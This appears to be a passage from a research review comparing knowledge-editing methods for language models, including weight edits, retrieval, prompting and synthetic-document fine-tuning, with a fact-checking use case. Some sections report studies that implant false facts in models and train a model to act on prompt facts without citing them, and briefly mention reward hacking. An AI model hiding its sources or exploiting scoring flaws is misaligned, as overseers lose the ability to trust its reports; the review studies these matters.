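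Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that all nine methods collapse completely on all four datasets. The word "not" lowers the Multi-CounterFact score by 29 points, so it does affect the model's output, and on WCF the model almost never produces the target word after "is not". In their results, negation errors are lower on WCF than on the other datasets for every method and both models, although they describe them as usually higher.

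### Why "not" has so little effect

The proposed explanation is that these methods link the last token of the subject to the target word and give little weight to the words in between. The search for the edit rewards any change that makes "English" likely, whether or not it represents anything about Darrieux's mother tongue. Liu and colleagues compare this to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which a little meaningless noise makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

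MEMIT makes the same change at "Darrieux" whether "is" or "is not" follows. The verb edits in the plausibility study had a similar weakness, because the key couldn't depend on words after the verb.

But an identical key doesn't make the error inevitable, because later layers process the edited vector together with "is" or "not" and could treat the two differently if the vector represented the fact properly. The ordinary search doesn't optimise for this. An editor could add negated prompts to the search and penalise the target word after "is not". This would be a good test of whether the problem lies in locate-then-edit methods themselves or only in the examples they train on. Liu and colleagues favour the view that the methods are at fault, but don't run this test.

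The WCF results are the strongest evidence against a purely mechanical explanation. The same method edits the same position in the same model, yet the error after "is not" is 6.2% on WCF, compared with 69.4% on Multi-CounterFact. Lower efficacy accounts for little of the difference. The gap is smaller on a looser measure, which counts how often the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one after "is not". This happens in 80.3% of WCF cases and 91.4% of Multi-CounterFact cases. The link between subject and target therefore seems to be present on WCF too, but some other word is usually more probable than either answer.

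The experiment also lacks an unedited baseline, and language models have trouble with negation even without editing. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unedited models often misclassify negated text as containing hallucinations, and that adding negated facts with AlphaEdit didn't solve the problem. If an unedited Llama often completed "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", the edited model would only be making the same mistake with the new answer.

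The study's most convincing results come from negative edits tested with "is", where that objection is much weaker. A model that learns Darrieux's mother tongue is not English should still answer "French". An unedited model should rarely output "English" here, but the edited one did so 81.5% of the time on Multi-CounterFact and 43.6% even on WCF.

Liu and colleagues also did not test a prompted baseline. They could have put the new fact above the question and asked for the same verdict, though they would have had to drop their instruction to judge statements "based only on your knowledge". Without that comparison, the results show a weakness of weight edits but do not show that prompting would do better. The study also omits ordinary fine-tuning, which might fail in the same way when it trains on one sentence per fact.

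### Superficial edits

An edited model often retains the old fact, which might explain why it completes a sentence one way and judges it another. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by removing weights from edited models. They trained a mask, a list of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero, on 3,000 factual edits, then applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training.

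Before masking, the edited models almost never preferred the old answer. With the mask, they preferred it for 68% to 82% of the unseen edits, depending on the model and the editing method (ROME or MEMIT). The mask removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the edited matrix. One mask works for many unrelated facts, so it can hardly be supplying the old answers itself, and they must still have been in the model.

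Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress old facts without erasing them. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend too strongly to it. In GPT-2 XL, the original answers had an average probability of 0.045 before editing, whereas ROME raised the probability of the new answers to 0.87. This fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit to one layer can override the others, but the old facts are strikingly easy to recover.

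Researchers call an edit superficial if the model returns to its original answer under certain prompts. Xie and colleagues, cited by Holmov and colleagues, traced this reversion partly to particular attention heads in later layers. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) also recovers original facts from models edited with MEMIT by changing only the prompt.

A true-or-false question may work like one of these prompts. The strong signal pushes the model towards the word "English", but that word is already in the statement and the model has to reply "True" or "False", so the old fact could decide the verdict. This reading of the two sets of results together is plausible, but neither study traced what happens inside a model while it gives a verdict.

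### Three ways to implant a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, supply the comparison with prompting that the verdict test lacks. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts ranged from plausible news events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each one they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, then used three methods to implant it:

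- For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and they kept the one that worked best.
- For mechanistic editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and inserted them with AlphaEdit.
- For synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They trained LoRA weights on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

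One study measured "belief depth", meaning how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. One of the false facts was that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

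Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on these tests, except with some of the obvious falsehoods. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. These models usually contained one implanted fact instead of thousands, so damage from long runs of edits can't fully explain why methods like AlphaEdit produce shallow changes.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is designed for facts with a short subject and a short answer. A claim such as "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by a narrow margin" has neither. Slocum and colleagues tried many rewordings of each claim, but these did not consistently improve the results. AlphaEdit might have done better on simple facts like Darrieux's mother tongue, although the verdict test suggests that those edits are shallow too.

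Prompting was much less robust than training on synthetic documents. The prompted model often gave up the implanted fact when the researchers told it that it had been trained on something false and asked it to rely on common sense, and also when it debated another model for four turns. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept the fact, and up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made little difference in a test on Qwen3-32B.

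These tests put prompting at a greater disadvantage than many classification tasks would. If a prompted model drops a claim when another instruction tells it to, it may just be following the newer instruction. A fact-checker who controls the whole prompt has little reason to argue with the model, but robustness would matter if the posts contained arguments against the correction.

### What truth probes detect

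Slocum and colleagues also looked for true-or-false verdicts inside the model using truth probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors and predict whether a statement is true. They trained the probes on general-knowledge statements, then applied them to pairs such as "Cakes bake at 450°F" and "Cakes bake at 350°F". An implanted fact passed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. Classifying each statement at random would produce this result 25% of the time.

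After either prompting or training on synthetic documents, probes usually classified the implanted statements as true, except for the most obvious falsehoods. But the prompted model did not reliably stand by these statements under pressure, so a probe classifying a statement as true is weak evidence that the model will keep asserting it.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single Llama 3.1 8B model and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the remaining one. The probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods. But among those implanted through synthetic documents, they missed all the events dated after the model's training ended and three of the five dated shortly before.

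A probe's ability to pick out a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have detected that difference. On most measures, the probability that the unedited model gave to a false fact explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well the model adopted the fact. The pattern is still encouraging for news corrections, which usually concern plausible recent events.

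The model typically began to accept a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, making them more varied had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved results on the tests of generality. This fits what Lampinen and colleagues found when they added written-out implications to training data. A full set of documents cost about $80 per fact with one model and $16 with a cheaper one, which is reasonable for an important fact but expensive for a thousand corrected posts.

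Implanting facts may also do less to change opinions and behaviour. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training a model on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted its attitudes on directly related questions but not its behaviour on later tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted the belief-depth tests to documents about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Training on these documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to reward hack.

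### In-context editing on facts

Zheng and colleagues compared in-context editing with ROME in 2023, using GPT-J and 2,000 facts from CounterFact. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, which is easier than producing the new answer exactly. The table gives the share of successes on each test, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three shares.

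| Model and method | Edited facts | Rewordings | Neighbouring facts unchanged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 100% | 99.6% | 78.5% | 91.5 |
| GPT-J, new fact with 32 demonstrations | 100% | 95.2% | 77.0% | 89.6 |
| GPT-J, new fact alone | 99.7% | 91.0% | 37.9% | 63.3 |
| OPT-175B, new fact with 32 demonstrations | 100% | 98.8% | 85.1% | 94.1 |

In-context editing almost matched ROME on GPT-J. Zheng and colleagues also report that it had a 30-point advantage in specificity, but they measured this by how far the correct answer's probability exceeded the other answer's on neighbouring facts (35.2 points against ROME's 5.0). ROME kept a slightly larger share of neighbouring facts correct. This comparison is also much older than those in Liu's study, and it used single edits and no true-or-false questions.

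Later researchers trained a small model to choose the demonstrations. The first system of this kind, DR-IKE, rewarded only successful edits, so it learned to discard the "retain" demonstrations that protect neighbouring facts. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, corrected this by subtracting penalties for failures on rewordings and neighbouring facts:

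r = E − λ₁·(1 − P) − λ₂·(1 − N)

E is 1 if the answer on the edited fact is correct and 0 if it is wrong. P and N are the same for a rewording of that fact and for a neighbouring fact. For example, if both penalties have a weight of 0.5, a prompt that leads to correct answers on the edit and the rewording but a wrong one on the neighbouring fact scores 0.5 instead of 1. The system adds one demonstration at a time and learns when to stop.

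On Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over five runs, the new system succeeded on 91.1% of edited facts, compared with 87.1% for DR-IKE. The share of neighbouring facts that stayed correct rose from 41.0% to 63.4%, but success on rewordings fell from 79.1% to 77.7%. A version trained only with Llama worked just as well on Mistral 7B, so the choice of demonstrations doesn't seem to depend much on the model.

The model still got more than a third of neighbouring facts wrong, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the limits of in-context learning. All their baselines were also prompts, so the study can't show whether in-context editing has overtaken weight edits since 2023. They also didn't test whether the model would judge the new fact true.

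### Training a model to accept facts in its prompt

Training on synthetic documents produces durable changes but requires a new run for each set of facts, while facts in a prompt are quick to change but their effect is easier to undo. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, combined the two methods. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each fact in a marked section of the prompt before its document. They then put a new fact in that section and tested whether the model treated it as existing knowledge.

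The main measure, the belief rate, counts a response only if it acts on the fact and never mentions the prompt as its source. For Qwen3-8B, the belief rate on unseen facts rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. A separate comparison gives about 0.54 for 100 facts, so the exact curve is uncertain, but the rate clearly rises with the number of training facts.

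Each fact had 100 documents, so the number of documents rose with the number of facts. More documents alone probably wouldn't have been enough, because in another experiment, training on 40 facts with 500 documents each (20,000 in total) produced a belief rate of only 0.32.

Part of the increase comes from models no longer mentioning the prompt. In the 40-fact experiment, the original model went along with the false fact in 30% of responses, but only 8% of responses did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger later added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source. This raised the belief rate further, but they acknowledge that the model could have learned to hide its source without believing the fact any more firmly.

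A Jacobian lens translates a model's internal vectors into the words they make more likely, which gives evidence beyond the wording of the answers. In the original model, the lens showed words such as "false" and "incorrect" much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In the trained model, the results for a false fact were much like those for a true one. The trained model therefore doesn't seem to represent the fact as false internally, at least in a form this tool can detect.

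The method also worked on claims from outside its own set of facts. On 25 false claims from FEVER and 25 false facts from another dataset, the belief rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000. Most of these claims were implausible, so genuine corrections might be easier to teach.

One of the robustness tests begins with a question similar to Liu's verdict question, asking the model what it knows about the false statement and whether the statement is accurate. The test then tells the model twice that reliable sources disagree. The trained model defended the statement more often than a model that was only prompted, but less often than one trained on documents about that statement.

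A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the supplied fact about 90% of the time after training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, but its belief rate without citing the prompt stayed at or below 0.2. This is a failure for Sutradhar and Roger because they want to study how models behave when they hold false beliefs. It would matter much less to a fact-checker, because a verdict on the Port Ellery post would be easier to check if the model named the correction it relied on.

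## Damage to other abilities and the retrieval alternative

An edit that corrects the verdict on the Port Ellery post could still make the model worse at other tasks. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues found that most weight editors eventually ruined the model, while a simple retrieval system had the best average score in every setting they tested. They make a strong case against repeatedly editing the same weights one fact at a time, but their explanation of the damage is much less convincing.

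### Editing one fact after another

The study covers nine methods that change or add parameters, and six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Two datasets supply short facts to insert, and a third, ELKEN, supplies events that each involve several facts. Ren and colleagues let the model write its own answer, whereas many editing tests give it the correct earlier tokens. A larger model judged the answers and agreed with people on 96% of 250 sampled cases.

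Their retrieval baseline is selective contextual reasoning (SCR). He, Song and Sun introduced it in *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) after finding that none of ten editing methods did well on every measure. SCR stores each new fact as text. For each query, a search program finds the most similar facts and the language model judges whether they are relevant. Relevant facts go into the prompt. If there are none, the model answers from the query alone. He, Song and Sun also worked on the 2026 study, so the two comparisons are not independent.

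The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after about 1,300 edits from ZsRE, made one at a time. "Implied facts" are answers that follow from an edit, such as reversed relationships.

| Method | Edited facts | Rewordings | Unrelated questions | Implied facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME, MEMIT, MEND or AdaLoRA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
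| WISE | 2.8% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 2.4% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

The zeros mean that the edited models could no longer answer even unrelated questions. Efficacy declined at very different rates:

| Method | 10 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 73% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 74% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 80% | 74% | 69% |
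| SCR | 97% | 91% | 85% | 84% |

MEMIT seems to work well at 500 edits but is useless at 1,000, so a test that uses too few edits can miss the collapse. SCR also gets worse as its store grows, losing about 13 points between 10 edits and the full set. AlphaEdit loses slightly more and starts much lower.

SCR has the highest average across the four measures but doesn't lead on every one. With single edits to Qwen3-14B, ROME had an efficacy of 68.5% and SCR only 49.3%. That SCR score is odd, because SCR reached 85.4% on the same model when it had to search the full set of facts, which should be harder. In the event test, SCR received the original description of each event, while the weight editors received short facts that GPT-4o had extracted from it.

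### Reasoning after editing

Ren and colleagues also gave five sets of mathematics problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Its average accuracy was 53.5% before editing.

| Method | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.7% | 0% |
| RECT | 45.1% | 0.03% |
| MEND | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9% | 53.1% |

(RECT, a variant of ROME that limits the size of changes, has exactly the same score on two of the five sets after 10 edits, so its 45.1% may contain a copying error.)

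AlphaEdit is a clear exception to the claim that parameter editing consistently damages core abilities. Its average score on three broader question sets fell only from 54.2% to 52.9% after 100 edits. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this but don't report these tests for AlphaEdit beyond 100 edits, where its efficacy starts to fall.

Even when an edit succeeds, the model's written reasoning can undo it. In one case, an edit changed the name of Eteocles' father to Dagobert. The model began with "Dagobert?", then rejected that answer and gave Clovis I, which is also wrong. A fact-checker using a reasoning model could lose an edited verdict in the same way.

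### The collapse account

Ren and colleagues explain the damage through the geometry of a layer's output. They run n texts through the model and record the output vectors at one layer. They then use a standard decomposition to find perpendicular directions along which these vectors vary. Each direction has a singular value σ that measures how much the vectors vary along it. The typical size of the signal along direction k is σ_k/√n.

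An edit changes the output vector. If c_k is the part of that change along direction k, its size relative to the normal signal is

R_k = √n·|c_k| / σ_k

The same absolute change is therefore proportionally much larger along a weak direction. At layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with n = 100,000, the largest singular value is about 303 and the smallest is 0.0000075. A change of 0.01 is about 1% of the normal signal along the strongest direction and about 420,000 times the normal signal along the weakest. Ren and colleagues call weak directions fragile and propose that later layers pass on the distortion in the vector until it affects unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

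The changes from repeated edits could add up. In the worst case, T edits all push the same way along a weak direction, and the relative change grows to T times that of one edit. If the edits push in random directions, 100 of them would typically produce about 10 times the change of one edit.

The theorem proves only the arithmetic, which follows almost immediately from the definition of R_k. It doesn't show that a large R_k harms any answer. The argument assumes that the layer has very weak directions, that each edit is small, and that the directions stay roughly fixed as edits accumulate. Contrary to the last assumption, Ren and colleagues found that the weak directions drift quickly, which they expect to make the damage worse. They call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

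The measurements support it less than they appear to. In Llama 3.1 8B, one edit changed the output at layer 30 by an average of 9.00 whether the editor was AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME, with the same spread and maximum. Different editors should not produce identical changes, so most of the figure probably comes from the measurement itself. In the DeepSeek model, AlphaEdit and MEMIT had the same average R_k at layer 5, about 337. One direction out of 4,096 accounts for practically all of that average, and its signal is so faint that it may be rounding error. Because the average was the same for both editors, this measure can't explain why MEMIT later collapsed and AlphaEdit didn't.

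Ren and colleagues also report that as ROME and MEMIT made more edits, larger distortions were associated with lower scores. For ROME, the rank correlation between distortion and efficacy was −0.86. But distortion and damage would both grow with the number of edits even if neither caused the other. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was only −0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

### Null-space edits

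AlphaEdit's defence against damage is to restrict where an edit can write. MEMIT balances new outputs against old ones, whereas AlphaEdit projects the weight change into the null space of the old keys, the set of input directions that they don't use. If the columns of K₀ are the old keys and P is a projection with P·K₀ = 0, the edited matrix W + ΔP treats them exactly as before:

(W + ΔP)·K₀ = W·K₀

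Suppose the only old key is (0, 1), and an edit has to change the output for the key (0.8, 0.6) by (2, 0). The smallest weight change that does this has rows (1.6, 1.2) and (0, 0), but it also changes the output for the old key by (1.2, 0). AlphaEdit can use only the first input direction, so its weight change has rows (2.5, 0) and (0, 0). This still changes the new key's output by (2, 0) and leaves the old key's output unchanged. However, it can change the outputs for unprotected keys more. For the key (1, 0), the output changes by 2.5 instead of 1.6.

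Keys from real text have at least a small component in nearly every direction, so AlphaEdit treats directions below a threshold as unused, and its protection is only approximate. Its results also depend on the model and settings. In a separate test by Ren and colleagues, raising one regularisation setting from 1 to 10 increased AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama 3.1 from 37.2% to 66.7% after the full series of ZsRE edits. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, efficacy was at or near zero at either value.

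*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEdit to 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using 1 to 10,000 training samples and multiple-choice tests. It reports that editing raised accuracy within the edited subject but made the models less robust on other subjects and on adversarial questions. With more data, the edits also began to contradict related knowledge. Null-space protection therefore doesn't seem to remove the trade-off, though it clearly postpones the collapse.

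Other methods reportedly handle far more edits. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning remained effective through 100,000 edits, and the paper on UltraEdit, a 2025 method for long series of edits, reports a million. Ren and colleagues tested neither method, so their conclusion that damage is largely independent of the algorithm goes beyond their evidence.

### All the edits at once

MEMIT's collapse may come more from repeated editing than from the number of facts. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025), each editor inserted its facts in one batch of between 1 and 2,048. The table gives results for GPT-J. CounterFact measures how often the new answer is more probable than the old one. LAMBADA tests general ability by having the model predict the last word of a passage.

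| Method | CounterFact, 1 edit | CounterFact, 2,048 edits | LAMBADA, 2,048 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 61.4% | 61.4% | 68.3% |
| MEMIT | 86.3% | 83.3% | 66.8% |
| LoRA | 68.1% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| All facts in the prompt | 76.2% | 58.1% | 63.8% |
| Four retrieved facts | 76.2% | 78.1% | 66.0% |

Making 2,048 edits with MEMIT did very little damage to the model's other abilities, though fewer edits destroyed Llama 3.1 when Ren and colleagues applied them one at a time. The models differ, but the edits were also applied differently. MEMIT solves for all the facts in a batch together, so later edits can't overwrite earlier ones. A publisher could keep a clean copy of the model and apply the full list of corrections to it at each update.

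Prompting failed with large batches because the facts no longer fitted in the context window. Retrieval avoided this, but the retrieved facts still slightly reduced the model's performance on LAMBADA. LoRA did worst, using settings that Pohl and colleagues had tuned for batches of 16.

MEMIT's lead on CounterFact partly reflects how the test was scored. With 16 edits, it led retrieval by 86.6% to 80.0% when the test compared probabilities, but trailed by 46.2% to 50.5% when the model had to write the answer. Pohl and colleagues also saw little change on several classification tasks, but this is weak evidence that editing leaves other abilities intact, because unedited GPT-J scored 51.7% on one of them, a two-label sentiment task, which is barely better than guessing.

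### What retrieval costs

In tests by Ren and colleagues, AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds per edit, while adding a fact to SCR's store took practically no time. With 1,000 facts stored, SCR took 1.75 seconds per query and the edited model took 0.83. Making 1,000 edits would take nearly four hours, so editing would take less total time than SCR only after about 15,300 queries, as long as the facts don't change.

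SCR also makes search errors. When it retrieved one fact per query, its efficacy was 80% with 100 facts in the store and 76% with 1,000. Retrieving five raised these figures to 97% and 91%. It changes answers to unrelated questions too. After the full series, only 46% of those answers were exactly the same as before, compared with 1% for AlphaEdit, 67% for WISE and 100% for GRACE. Some of the changes may be harmless differences in wording.

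Retrieval had more mixed results in a comparison from outside the group. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) tested single edits to Qwen2.5-7B on CounterFact, using a score that combines efficacy, rewordings and neighbouring facts. Retrieval scored 0.53, ROME 0.78 and WISE 0.95. Retrieval did worst on neighbouring facts, keeping only 41% of the old answers. On RippleEdits, which tests the consequences of an edit, retrieval led with 43.8%, against 16.8% for AlphaEdit and 14.2% for WISE. Retrieval's most consistent advantage is therefore that it lets the model reason with a new fact.

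Adding edits to retrieval didn't help with facts. Combining AlphaEdit with SCR lowered the average score at every number of edits Ren and colleagues tried, from 55.7% to 48.6% with the full set. In the fake news study, however, editing improved a model that had retrieved examples. This is probably because a retrieved fact usually contains the whole answer, so an edit has little to add and can do harm, whereas a labelled post about a similar story gives only partial evidence for the right verdict on a new one.

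### Overwritten weights and added ones

The evidence on lost reasoning comes only from ROME, RECT, MEND and AlphaEdit, which all change the model's original weights. Ren and colleagues report no mathematics scores for methods that add parameters instead, so their results don't show that C2EFND's experts would damage Llama's reasoning.

Their factual tests do cover added parameters, and freezing the original weights was not enough to prevent damage. AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA, had an efficacy of 58.8% after single edits to Llama 2 13B. After the full series of edits, it scored zero on both edited and unrelated questions. LoRA's added weights affect every query, so they can spoil every answer even though the original weights are unchanged. WISE and GRACE switch off their added parameters for most queries and preserved unrelated answers much better, though WISE learned almost nothing on Llama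 3.1.

Like AdaLoRA, C2EFND can affect unrelated queries, because its router sends every query through two experts. However, each expert is trained on all the posts about an event, while AdaLoRA was trained on one fact at a time, the practice that Yang and colleagues criticised. AdaLoRA's collapse is a good reason to test C2EFND on unrelated tasks, but it does not show that C2EFND would fail them.

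The geometric argument applies to any change in a layer's output, so it doesn't separate the two kinds of edit. It would even apply to prompting, because Dherin and colleagues showed that a prompt acts on each token like a small weight change. But a prompt's effect ends with the query, so it can't build up over a thousand edits.

### Confidence and decision thresholds

Many classification systems apply a label automatically only when the model gives it a high probability. A platform might label a post as fake if the model gives "fake" a probability of at least 0.8, and send all other posts to a person. This works well only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the labels it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct.

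Suppose a model labels 60 posts as fake with a probability of 0.85, and 51 of them (85%) are fake. That probability is high enough for the platform to label all 60 automatically. An edit then raises the number of correct verdicts on these posts to 54 (90%) but lowers the probability to 0.75, so the platform sends every post to a person. If an edit instead left the probability at 0.85 and reduced the correct verdicts to 39, the platform would wrongly label 21 posts without anyone checking.

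Both kinds of error occur after factual edits. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with ROME, MEND and in-context editing. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on reworded questions. Average confidence can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
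|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 20.5% | 24.3% | +3.8 points |
| ROME | 64.2% | 55.6% | −8.6 points |
| MEND | 32.9% | 52.3% | +19.4 points |
| In-context editing | 69.4% | 53.6% | −15.8 points |

Successful edits tended to leave the model underconfident. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an editing method stops once the new answer is more probable than the alternatives, without making its probability match the model's accuracy. This can't explain the in-context result, where nothing was trained and the gap between confidence and accuracy is larger than for ROME. Poor calibration is therefore not a reason to prefer prompting to weight edits. Calibration more often improved on the exact questions used for editing.

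These results may not carry over directly to labels. Hasegawa and colleagues multiplied the token probabilities in answers of several tokens, which lowers the answer's probability, while a label can be a single token. They also scored the unedited model on the original facts and the edited models on new facts, so the rows are based on different answers.

A platform can often correct uniform underconfidence by using labelled posts to choose a new threshold, such as 0.7 in the example above. It would have to recheck the threshold after each round of edits. A single new threshold would not be enough if the edits made the model underconfident about some events and overconfident about others.

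### Knowing when an edit applies

Retrieval systems and switched editors such as WISE have to decide whether a stored edit applies to a query. Singh argues that current benchmarks can't measure this decision. He ran 1,689 queries from three datasets through an editor with three options: recite the stored answer, reason from retrieved text, or ignore the edits and let the model answer normally. For each query, he tried every available option and recorded which gave a correct answer.

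A perfect chooser would have scored 78.7%, and so would a fixed rule that recites the answer where possible and otherwise reasons from the text. Ignoring the edits worked on 19 queries, but another option also worked on all 19. This is because every question is about an edited fact, so a system loses nothing by always applying an edit.

Singh then deleted the relevant edit from the store for a random half of the queries. Ignoring the remaining edits became the only correct option for 52 queries, and a perfect chooser beat the fixed rule by 4.2 points. Deleting edits creates these cases artificially, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what to expect in real use.

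Singh's finding holds for the accuracy questions he tested, but not for every part of these benchmarks. An editor that applies its edits too widely does badly on locality questions. Singh's own editor scored only about 0.82 on CounterFact's locality questions with Qwen2.5-7B. The court-topic task also includes cases where the model should keep its old behaviour. The problem is most serious when a study reports only efficacy, or uses only accuracy questions to tune when an edit is applied.

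For classification, it is harder to define when a stored correction applies. The correction to the Port Ellery post clearly applies to a rewording of that post and not to a question about arithmetic. A new post about another mayor's resignation is less clear, because the stored label may be useful evidence about the new post but doesn't determine its label.
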